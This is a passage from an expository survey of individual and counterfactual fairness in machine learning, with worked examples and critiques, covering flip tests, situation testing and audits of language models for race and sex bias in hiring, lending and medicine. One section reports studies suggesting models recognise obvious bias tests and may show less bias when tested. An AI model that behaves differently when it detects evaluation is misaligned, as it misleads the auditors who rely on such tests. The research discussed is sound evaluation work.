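Dwork and colleagues say that one of the most challenging parts of their framework is justifying the assumption that such a measure is available. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and want it to be public and open to revision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that this is not simple for policymakers, and that what counts as similar in one context may not in another. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) also asks where the measure would come from, and mentions Ilvento's proposal to include a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) raises the technical problem that the right measure will often not be a simple function of the features the learning algorithm receives.

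A human arbiter may be prejudiced. An arbiter who thinks women are less suited to engineering will put a large distance between equally good men and women, and a classifier that favours the men can then satisfy the formula. So whoever chooses d must already know which differences between people justify different treatment, which is most of what a definition of fairness should tell us. A classifier that treats everyone equally badly also satisfies the formula.

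The best reply is that organisations already make such judgements when they use credit scores or admission criteria, and publishing d lets others challenge them. This is a good reason to use the framework, but it doesn't show that satisfying the formula is enough for fairness.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the person they would have been. They assume a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature arises from other features and from unrecorded background factors U. A classifier is counterfactually fair if

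P(Ŷ(S←s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(S←s′) = y | X = x, S = s)

for every prediction y and every other value s′ of the sensitive attribute. Ŷ(S←s′) is the prediction that the person would have received with the value s′, after the change has affected everything that depends on it. Both sides are about the same person, whose actual record is x and s.

For example, suppose an employer accepts applicants with at least five years of experience, and experience follows the equation

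X = U + 2S.

Here S is 1 for men and 0 for women, and U stands for everything else that affects experience. Men get two extra years of experience, perhaps because employers hire them sooner.

A woman with U = 4 has four years of experience and is therefore below the cutoff. If we change only the entry for sex, she still has four years and the employer still rejects her. To find out what would have happened if she had been a man, we follow three steps:

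1. Infer the background factors from her record. Since X is 4 and S is 0, U is 4.
2. Set S to 1 and keep U the same.
3. Recalculate the record and the decision. X is now 6, so the employer accepts her.

The table below adds two other applicants.

| Applicant | U | Years of experience | Decision | Decision if only the entry for sex changes | Years if their sex had been different | Decision in that case |
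|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 4 | 4 | − | − | 6 | + |
| Man B | 3 | 5 | + | + | 3 | − |
| Woman C | 5 | 5 | + | + | 7 | + |

The employer's rule passes the twin test but is not counterfactually fair to A or B. Accepting people if X − 2S is at least 4 would be counterfactually fair to everyone, because X − 2S equals U. This rule accepts both women and rejects the man. But B can point out that C has the same five years of experience and got the job. The new rule fails the twin test for anyone with at least four and fewer than six years of experience.

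B and C have the same records, but their background factors are 3 and 5. Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that two people from different groups may happen to have the same features X, but one person's X would generally change if they belonged to the other group. Under the equation above, no man and woman can share both U and X, so any pair we choose will differ in something besides sex. We have to decide whether U or X should match.

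The similarity framework gives the twin test if people with the same X are at distance zero, and a form of counterfactual fairness if people with the same U are. Kusner and colleagues note the second result for predictions that are deterministic functions of U.

Which match is better depends on why the employer cares about experience. If experience is mainly a sign of ability or effort, U is probably a better sign, since it removes the head start that men received. If the job requires skills that take five years to learn, A lacks them, and the reason she lacks them doesn't help the employer. Silva raises a similar worry about loans. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced may be more likely to default, so a counterfactually fair loan could leave the owner in debt. Silva suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, and argues that public funds or tax incentives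 could spread the risk. This is a reasonable answer, but a bank can't provide public funds or tax incentives by changing its classifier.

### An experiment with law students

Kusner and colleagues applied their definition to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades without bias by race or sex. They believed that both attributes affected students' earlier grades and entrance exam scores, so they couldn't use these features directly.

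One model predicted only from an estimate of each student's "knowledge", an unrecorded variable assumed to influence all the grades and scores. Another used only the part of each student's earlier grades and exam score that race and sex didn't explain. The typical error was 0.929 for the knowledge model and 0.918 for the other, compared with 0.894 for a model that simply left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything.

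They then simulated how the predictions would have changed if a student's race or sex had been different. The two ordinary models' predictions changed with race but hardly changed with sex, because sex had little effect on grades and scores in the fitted causal model. The simulation assumed the knowledge model was true, so it can't show whether that model describes real students. Kusner and colleagues defend this as normal practice for testing causal methods, and say their aim was to see how the methods perform when the assumptions hold.

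### Allowing some effects

Counterfactual fairness in its basic form counts every effect of the sensitive attribute as unfair. This is too strict if some effects are acceptable. At Berkeley, sex influenced which department people applied to, and the department influenced their chances of admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, a counterfactually fair admissions process at Berkeley would have to satisfy demographic parity. The process would therefore have to offset the effect of women applying to more competitive departments.

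Kusner and colleagues suggest a path-specific version for such cases. We first decide which causal paths from the sensitive attribute are unfair. We then change the attribute along those paths and keep the features on the other paths as they are. If we consider the path through choice of department acceptable, for example, we ask whether a woman who applied to a department would have been admitted to it had she been a man.

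In the employment example, suppose one of the men's two extra years comes from prejudiced hiring and the other from a choice the employer is allowed to consider. A woman with three years of experience would have had five as a man, enough for the job. If we correct only for prejudiced hiring, she would have had four, still too few, so her rejection is fair under the path-specific version.

If every path through the recorded features is acceptable, only the entry for sex changes, and the comparison is the twin test again. Deciding which paths are acceptable requires the same kind of judgement as deciding which features can explain an acceptance gap. Silva considers path-specific versions conceptually simple but warns that they are hard to implement.

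### Can sex or race vary on its own?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea of changing a person's race or sex and seeing what follows. Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong way to detect discrimination, in both law and social science. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the objection for causal diagrams. Such diagrams assume "modularity", meaning that we can change one causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this fails for sex because many of its supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status.

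They compare sex to religion. Going to Mass on Sunday and believing that the Pope is infallible are part of what makes someone's religion Catholicism, not effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics began to attend a Saturday service at a temple instead, a modular diagram would imply that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same other effects. Similarly, if men and women applied to mathematics departments at equal rates, being a woman would no longer mean quite what it means now.

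Their other main example is an admissions officer who rejects everyone with attached earlobes. The officer may be irrational or unkind, but this isn't the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because hardly anything else in society depends on earlobes, whereas sex is connected with people's careers, education and standing. A causal model that isolates "sex on its own" would remove the connections that make sex discrimination so serious.

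The earlobe example explains well why some attributes are sensitive and others aren't, but it is less convincing as an objection to testing a classifier. A classifier is a function, so we can change the entry for sex and see what it returns without imagining a different society. We can also suppose that one woman has six years of experience without changing what it means to be a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that we can imagine such changes for individuals, but reply that causal models are meant to describe general relationships. That reply is strongest against questions about whole groups, such as whom Berkeley would have admitted if women had applied to the same departments as men.

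The objection also shows that it can be unclear where the sensitive attribute ends and the other features begin. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a book chapter, discusses researchers who sent black and white testers to bargain for cars. The researchers matched the testers' clothes and gave them scripts, but did not try to remove differences in accent. The chapter defends this by arguing that accent is part of how we understand race. Someone who considers accent a separate feature would want the testers to sound the same, and more data on car prices couldn't settle the disagreement.

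Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what we change when we suppose that Nora, a Latina who was refused a bank loan, had not been Latina. They consider three views of race. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct whose point is to help fight injustice, they doubt that we can vary it separately from that purpose. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may need the third view, that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

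This conclusion doesn't follow. Money is a social construct too, but we can sensibly ask what someone would have done with more of it. Someone who thinks race is socially constructed can say that being treated as Latina affects a person's education and income, and a causal model can try to describe those effects. Kasirzadeh and Smart also take counterfactual fairness to imply that everything else about Nora stays the same. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what doesn't causally depend on race, so this criticism applies better to the twin test. But Kasirzadeh and Smart are right to ask how we would know what doesn't depend on race.

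Kusner and colleagues reply to such doubts that "race" is shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which researchers can make. For instance, they can change the name on a job application, which changes the race an employer perceives. This is a good defence of experiments on employers, but it doesn't help much with the equation for experience. A new name on an application can't show how many years a woman would have worked if she had been a man. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models more modestly, saying they make the assumptions behind our ideas of fairness explicit. The critics could accept this, since their complaint is partly that such assumptions stay hidden.

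### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. Part of their argument is that if a prediction depends only on U, and U has the same distribution among men and women, then both groups receive the same mix of predictions. In the employment example, accepting everyone with U of at least 4 would then give men and women the same acceptance rate.

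This result depends on the causal model. Counterfactual fairness allows a classifier to use features that the sensitive attribute doesn't cause, even if they are correlated with it. For example, an applicant's ethnicity doesn't cause their mother's, so a rule that accepts people according to their mother's ethnicity is counterfactually fair with respect to their own. Such a rule can still produce a very large gap in acceptance rates between ethnic groups. Kusner and colleagues would normally expect the mother's ethnicity to count as sensitive too, but Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, stresses that the definition doesn't require this.

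Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that any classifier satisfying demographic parity is counterfactually fair. They treat the classifier's own prediction as the background factor U in a causal model where U doesn't depend on sex, so changing sex can't change the prediction. Silva objects that naming a number U doesn't make it a real cause of anything. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves, and cite a result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the model is given. Silva's argument is stronger, because if developers may choose any model that suits their classifier, a rejected applicant learns nothing from the label "counterfactually fair" beyond the acceptance rates.

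An example similar to Silva's shows the difference. Suppose half the women have three years of experience and half have five, while half the men have five and half have seven. An employer accepts the women with five years and the men with seven, so it accepts 50% of each group. Here are two possible accounts of how many years of experience each woman would have had if she had been a man.

| | Woman with 3 years | Woman with 5 years |
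|---|---|---|
| Every woman would have had two more years | 5 | 7 |
| The women would have changed places | 7 | 5 |

In the first case, the decision about each woman would have been the same, so the rule is counterfactually fair to them. In the second, the woman with three years would have had seven and got the job. A complete reversal is unlikely, but a milder version is quite plausible, because the obstacles that hold one woman back may not affect another. Both accounts fit the recorded data equally well. Even an experiment that assigned people's sex at random could not distinguish them, because nobody would observe the same person as both a man and a woman.

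Rosenblatt and Witter also make a practical case for simpler methods. One of their methods measures how far each person is above or below their own group's average and converts this to the scale of the whole population. On the law school data, it had a typical error of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for Kusner and colleagues' knowledge model, and both appeared to satisfy demographic parity. The simple method also keeps everyone in the same order within their group. Silva replies that counterfactual fairness was never meant to guarantee that order, and that we should expect reordering with such noisy data.

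Recent papers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the equivalence as established. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) states that counterfactual fairness doesn't necessarily produce fairness between groups. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a more limited connection. Under its causal model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people who share a value of a background variable recovered from their records. If the causal model is right, developers could use existing statistical methods.

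*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why the difference matters with the example of a university that could satisfy demographic parity by admitting only women who had faced few barriers. Counterfactual fairness is meant to correct for the barriers each applicant faced, but it can do so only as far as the assumed causal model describes them correctly. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, points out that people with different causal models may disagree about how far the same criterion is met. In the example with three, five and seven years of experience, two auditors could agree on every record and every decision and still disagree about whether the employer had treated the woman with three years fairly.

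## How is a trained model tested with matched people?

To check whether a trained model passes the twin test, a tester can run it twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's sex. This means changing one entry if the model takes a table as input, but for a language model, which takes text, the tester usually changes the applicant's name.

### The flip test

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, say that software shows "causal discrimination" if changing only certain characteristics, such as sex or race, changes its output. Their score is the share of possible records for which this happens. Their program, Themis, estimates the score in these steps:

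1. Create a record by choosing a random value for every characteristic.
2. Run the classifier on this record.
3. Run it on records that differ only in the chosen characteristics, until one gets a different answer or none are left.
4. If one got a different answer, count the original record as a failure.
5. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough.

If a share p of r random records fail the test, the margin of error for the failure rate is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. Measuring a failure rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points therefore takes about 240 records. The tester doesn't need to know which answers are correct, because the test only compares the classifier's answers with each other.

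Suppose the characteristic has two values, as with sex. Let a be the share of pairs in which the classifier accepts only the man, and b the share in which it accepts only the woman. The causal score is a + b, but the acceptance gap on the generated records is a − b, so unequal treatment in opposite directions cancels out in the gap.

This happened with a decision tree that Galhotra and colleagues built using Kamiran and colleagues' method, which changes the splits to avoid dependence on sex. On the Adult data, the tree's gap between the sexes was 0.52 points and its causal score was 11.27%, so it must have favoured one sex in about 5.9% of pairs and the other in about 5.4%. Other classifiers in the study avoided discrimination on one attribute but discriminated on another. A naive Bayes model designed to avoid racial discrimination gave a different answer for 0.08% of records when race changed,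 but for 34.5% when sex changed.

Scores for different characteristics are not directly comparable. A record counts as a failure if any alternative value changes the answer, so a characteristic with dozens of values gives each record many more chances to fail than one with two. One ordinary decision tree scored 98.1% for country and race together because, for nearly every record, some other combination of the two would have reversed the decision. The tree could still have relied heavily on other characteristics.

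Verma and Rubin's *Fairness Definitions Explained* reports a flip test on the German Credit data. They trained a logistic regression and, for each married or divorced applicant in the test set, created a copy with the opposite sex. The prediction changed for 8.8% of these applicants.

Verma and Rubin don't explain how they chose the replacements, and it isn't clear exactly what they changed, because a single field records both sex and marital status. It has separate values for married men and divorced men but only one for women who are married or divorced, and the data include no single women. To change a woman's record to a man's, the tester has to decide whether he is married or divorced. In this model, a married man's log-odds of good credit are 0.04 higher than those of an otherwise identical woman, and a divorced man's are 0.06 lower. Neither change can move a probability by more than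 1.5 percentage points, so 8.8% is a surprisingly high rate.

They then retrained the model without any features about sex. No prediction changed, which they took as a sign that no other feature was acting as a proxy for sex. But a classifier that never had those features always passes this test, even if it relies on proxies.

### Finding the pairs that fail

Themis chooses each entry of a record independently, so the men and women it generates have the same mix of jobs, incomes and family situations, unlike real men and women. Measuring the gap on these random records therefore can't reveal redlining. For example, the rule that rejects everyone who applies for a job in education has a gap of 60 points among the ten job applicants, but no gap among random records, where men are as likely as women to apply for such jobs. Galhotra and colleagues recommend also testing records that resemble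 an organisation's actual customers, and call discrimination found this way "apparent discrimination".

Random records also include many people who don't exist, such as female husbands. Galhotra and colleagues warn that leaving them out can hide discrimination, and they have a point, since one failing pair of any kind proves that the classifier uses the sensitive attribute. But a failure on a record that no applicant resembles currently harms nobody. To count the customers who would have received a different answer, a bank should flip the sensitive attribute in its customers' records. Invented records are more useful as a warning about future customers, who may be different.

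Random sampling works well for estimating how often a classifier fails, but a directed search finds rare failures faster. In a logistic regression, for example, sex adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so flipping a person's recorded sex changes the decision only if their other features put them within that amount of the cutoff. A tester can start from any record, alter a few features, keep the alterations that bring the score closer to the cutoff, and flip the sex again. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* uses a genetic algorithm to search. The number of failures found by a directed search depends on how long the tester searched, so it should not be reported as a rate.

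A tester may also want to know which combinations of characteristics affect a classifier's answers. Themis skips combinations whose result follows from that of a smaller one. If changing sex alters the answer for at least 20% of records, then allowing both sex and race to change must alter it for at least 20% too, so Themis doesn't need to test the pair. When Galhotra and colleagues searched for combinations with a causal score of at least 75%, skipping tests this way reduced their number by a factor of 148 on average, though by far less for some classifiers.

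### Situation testing

Sometimes the tester has only a list of past decisions, because a person made them or because the owner of the model won't let anyone run it. The tester then has to compare real people. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed a way to do this in 2011, which they based on "situation testing", an experiment in which two nearly identical people apply for the same thing. As Lenders explains in her thesis, their algorithm takes each rejected member of the disadvantaged group and finds the k most similar people in each group. For a rejected woman, the score is

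share accepted among the k nearest men − share accepted among the k nearest women.

If the score is above a threshold, the algorithm flags her as a possible victim of discrimination.

The result depends on how similarity is measured. Applicant 7, a native woman with a high-school degree, applied for a job in education and was turned down. The table compares her with the other nine applicants using two distance measures. In the first, each difference in ethnicity, degree or job type adds 1 to the distance. In the second, a difference in job type adds 3 instead.

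| Applicant | Sex | Outcome | Distance, equal weights | Distance, job type counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Men | + | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Man | + | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Man | + | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Man | − | 3 | 5 |
| 6 and 9 | Women | − | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | Woman | + | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | Woman | + | 1 | 3 |

With k = 1 and equal weights, the nearest woman is applicant 10 and the nearest men are applicants 1 and 3. All three got the job, so the score is 0. If job type is given triple weight, the nearest women are applicants 6 and 9, who were turned down, and the score rises to 100 points even though the decisions are the same.

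To avoid setting the weights by hand, Lenders and Calders proposed in 2021 to learn them from the data. Their distance between persons x and y is

d(x, y) = √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²),

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i. The algorithm chooses weights that put people with the same label close together and people with different labels far apart. It makes these comparisons only among men and among women, never between a man and a woman. This matters for a feature such as height, which may predict who gets hired only because men are taller and the employer prefers men. Among men alone, height then tells us nothing about who was hired, and Lenders and Calders prove that the best weight for such a feature is zero.

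They also compare each woman only with men, because the treatment of other women doesn't show how a man in her position would have fared. They acknowledge that if an employer hires 80% of equally capable men and women, the algorithm could flag every rejected woman, even though nobody discriminated. They therefore set the threshold by calculating the same score for rejected men, and flag a woman only if her score is higher than nearly all of theirs.

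On the Adult data, the learned distance gave priority to features that predict income. For one divorced person with a capital gain of 5,455, the ten nearest neighbours by Luong and colleagues' distance were all divorced but had an average gain of only 1,956. With the learned distance, the average gain was 5,092, but only three neighbours were divorced. The data did not record who had suffered discrimination, so Lenders and Calders could judge only whether the neighbours looked sensible.

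Learning the weights from past decisions can make the test miss discrimination that works through neighbourhood. If a bank refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods, the neighbourhood predicts refusal among white applicants as well as black ones. It then gets a large weight, and the test compares a refused black applicant with refused white applicants from the same neighbourhood.

The opposite problem arises when people in one group have no close neighbours in the other. Applicant 7 applied for a job in education and no man in the table did, so the men nearest to her all applied for other kinds of jobs. Compared only with men, she gets the maximum score even under the rule that rejects all applicants for education jobs, although that rule passes every flip test. Lenders recommends that a human auditor decide whether the neighbours are similar enough, and doesn't consider the result a legal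 judgement.

### From employers to language models

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them invented applications. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with names typical of white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of black Americans, a difference of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 points.

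Researchers now give similar applications to language models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about invented people, such as whether to offer someone a job, a mortgage or a visa. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the probability that Claude would answer yes.

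Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who weren't white than for otherwise identical white men. It was less likely to answer yes for people over 60. When names indicated race and gender, the differences by race were much smaller, and the difference for black people was no longer statistically significant.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out one flaw in this early test. Yes was supposed to be the good answer in every scenario, but two scenarios asked whether to block a caller or suspend an account, so a group that got more yeses there was doing worse.

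### Hiring audits that disagree

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a much larger test modelled on the study by Kline and colleagues. They matched invented candidates to 6,006 real American job postings and asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically black name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference.

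The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in the original text and then moved the models closer to neutrality. This may be right, but they tested only one model from 2023. Claude 2.0 also came out that year and already favoured people who weren't white, so the year of release can't be the whole explanation.

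The gaps also don't show how many individual decisions changed. We can use the published gaps and the number of pairs with different answers to work out how often each model accepted only one of the two candidates.

| Model | Pairs with different answers | Only the white name accepted | Only the black name accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 (5.8%) | 953 | 443 | 2.1 points for white names |
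| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,643 (15.2%) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 points for black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 547 (2.3%) | 193 | 354 | 0.7 points for black names |

Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two profiles in about one pair in seven, although its gap was only 3 points. Some white candidates it rejected would have been accepted with the black name from their pair, and many black candidates it rejected would have been accepted with the white name. But the names in a pair differ in more than race, so we can't tell from one pair whether race changed the answer.

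Other hiring studies mostly agree that recent models favour women, but the result depends on whether the model is asked about hiring or pay. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found models up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, but the models recommended lower pay for women, in some cases around 89 cents for each dollar recommended for men. An employer who tested only the hiring decision would miss this pay gap.

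Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models scored applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. With 36 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, no difference was significant. In hiring, applications with black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names on a five-point scale, and the yes-or-no decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points.

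This doesn't show that the models treat everyone alike. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty in hiring rankings as large as one an earlier study reported, but their tests of lending and emergency medicine weren't sensitive enough to do the same. They had only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

### Telling bias from chance

A language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose it recommends a treatment 95% of the time, whatever the patient's sex. If we ask once about a man and once about a woman, the two answers will differ in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. A tester who counts changed answers would report that flip rate for an unbiased model.

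Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, argue that testers must measure how often a model's answers change when the same prompt is repeated. They cite a study of six models in which repeating a clinical prompt changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of decisions. Earlier tests of five models in emergency medicine had found that changing the patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of answers. Chance could easily explain the lower end of that range, but the upper end is harder to explain that way.

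Chance is less of a problem for the gap, because random changes should favour each group about equally often. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, relies on this. If b pairs favour one group and c pairs favour the other, it calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo and race, b is 953 and c is 443, so the value is about 186, which is too large for random variation in the answers to plausibly explain.

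Young and Matthews applied these precautions to pain treatment, where doctors have often given less medication to black and Hispanic patients than to white ones. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, stated directly or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main study was statistically significant after correction. The models' estimates of patients' pain were practically the same for every group.

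The evidence on opioids was weaker. In a smaller study of four models, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models chose to give them. The choice of model had a far larger effect than any they detected from the patient's characteristics. Depending on the configuration, the white male patient received the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses.

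### What a name signals

A typically black name may also suggest that someone is poor, young or from a particular region. If a model responds to the name, we don't know whether it would respond to a different sign of the same race. Using many names reduces the risk that one odd name decides the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, used 320 first names from a collection based on voter and mortgage records, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. But if most of the names for one group suggest a lower income, adding more such names doesn't help.

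Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four ways of indicating that a user is black or white: a name, a direct statement, an earlier conversation with a user from that group, and, for black users, African American dialect. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries and the law. They chose questions whose correct answer didn't depend on the user's race or gender.

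A signal's effect was the change it made in a model's answers compared with giving no signal. Three different lists of names had almost identical effects, with correlations of about 0.99. Different kinds of signal for the same race had less similar effects, with an average correlation of only about 0.66, and dialect was the least like the others. The "black" and "white" versions of the same kind of signal had very similar effects, with a correlation of about 0.98. The effect therefore depended more on how the prompt indicated race than on which race it indicated. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the gap between black and white users depended on the signal.

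Dialect isn't just a sign of race, since it also changes the wording of the question, which again raises the problem of whether an attribute can vary on its own. But people who speak a dialect use it with chatbots, so an unfavourable response to it affects them whether or not we call it discrimination. A company that tests only names can't conclude that its model treats black users fairly in general.

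### Realistic prompts and recognisable tests

Most audits use short, simple prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that this can hide differences. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés with changed names and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, they found little or no bias. They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of black candidates. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

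Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that praise for diversity in the company description caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it.

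These results don't directly contradict Vohra and Ravikiran's, because the later study used newer models and minimal prompts. The newer models may be less biased, or the minimal prompts may not have revealed their bias. To find out, someone would have to run the newer models with an employer's actual instructions.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who had requested financial help. When the requests were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model always split the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, it split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average difference between the amounts given to white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that tests with matched people underestimate bias because models show less bias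 when a test is obvious.

There are other explanations. Giving equal amounts to people with identical requests is simply the right answer. The $121 is also an average of absolute differences, which can't cancel out, so random variation makes it larger. Requests about different situations leave more room for that variation.

As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank applications that were identical except for an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models ranked these applicants equally every time, just as they did when the names signalled different races. When asked what an obvious test was for, the models identified it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time, compared with 2% for disguised tests. It is unclear whether identifying the obvious tests changes the models' answers, because every obvious test also contained otherwise identical applications.

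The result can also depend on how the question is asked. In Lukk's study, models rated black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than white ones when they saw one request at a time, but placed Asian claimants slightly lower when they ranked several requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or medicine, but they found that candidates gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking by being first on the list. That was at least as large as any effect of race they measured, so a tester who always lists the white candidate first could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

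### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Tamkin and colleagues greatly reduced the differences in Claude 2.0's decisions by adding to the prompt that discrimination is illegal, or by asking the model to consider how to avoid it before deciding. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, including one from that study, and found that they worked with simple prompts but not with realistic ones.

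Removing names is not enough either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This is what we would expect if the models were using the college as a proxy for race, though the colleges also differ in other ways.

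Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing what happens inside the model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for black and white people, and for women and men, to find a direction u in which each pair of groups differed. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation vector v by

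v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. For example, if the average for men is 4 and the average for women is 2, every résumé gets the value 3. The rest of the information is unchanged. This is similar to averaging out the sensitive attribute in a classifier, but it happens before the model's decision.

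In four open models, this method kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, even with realistic prompts. It also reduced the bias from college names, although the researchers hadn't used college names to find the directions. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by half a point or less in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the others. To use the method, an employer needs the model's activations, which companies that sell online access to their models generally don't provide.

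Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for testing its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an employer who read only the reasoning would not have seen their effect.

### When the answers should differ

A flip test assumes that matched people should receive the same answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this assumption is wrong for some questions. For example, the military draft in the United States applies to men but not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about it misinforms one of them. The paper introduces 16,000 questions that test whether models distinguish between groups when they should. In tests of ten models, existing methods for reducing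 bias could make models worse at this.

The objection has little force for decisions about loans or job interviews, where a different answer for a woman needs a very good reason. It is stronger for medical advice. A doctor who sees a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain should consider pregnancy, so it is correct for a model to change its advice when the patient is changed to a man. If the model also recommends less pain relief for the woman, the flip test counts both changes the same way. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which parts of the advice should stay the same before the number of changed answers can measure discrimination.

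## How does the twin test relate to group fairness criteria?

A classifier that passes the twin test can satisfy one group criterion and violate another. The twin test depends only on the classifier's decision rule, while group criteria also depend on who applies and often on whether the predictions are correct.

Demographic parity, the goal of *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, ignores whether predictions are right. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes a company that satisfies it by hiring the same share of men and women, but chooses the men carefully and the women carelessly. In the chapter's example, the women it hired would later seem to perform worse, which would give them a bad track record. Other criteria therefore compare the classifier's decisions with people's actual labels.

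### Four criteria that use the labels

Let Y be a person's label and Ŷ the prediction, and let m and f stand for men and women. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define equalized odds as

P(Ŷ = + | Y = y, m) = P(Ŷ = + | Y = y, f) for y = + and y = −.

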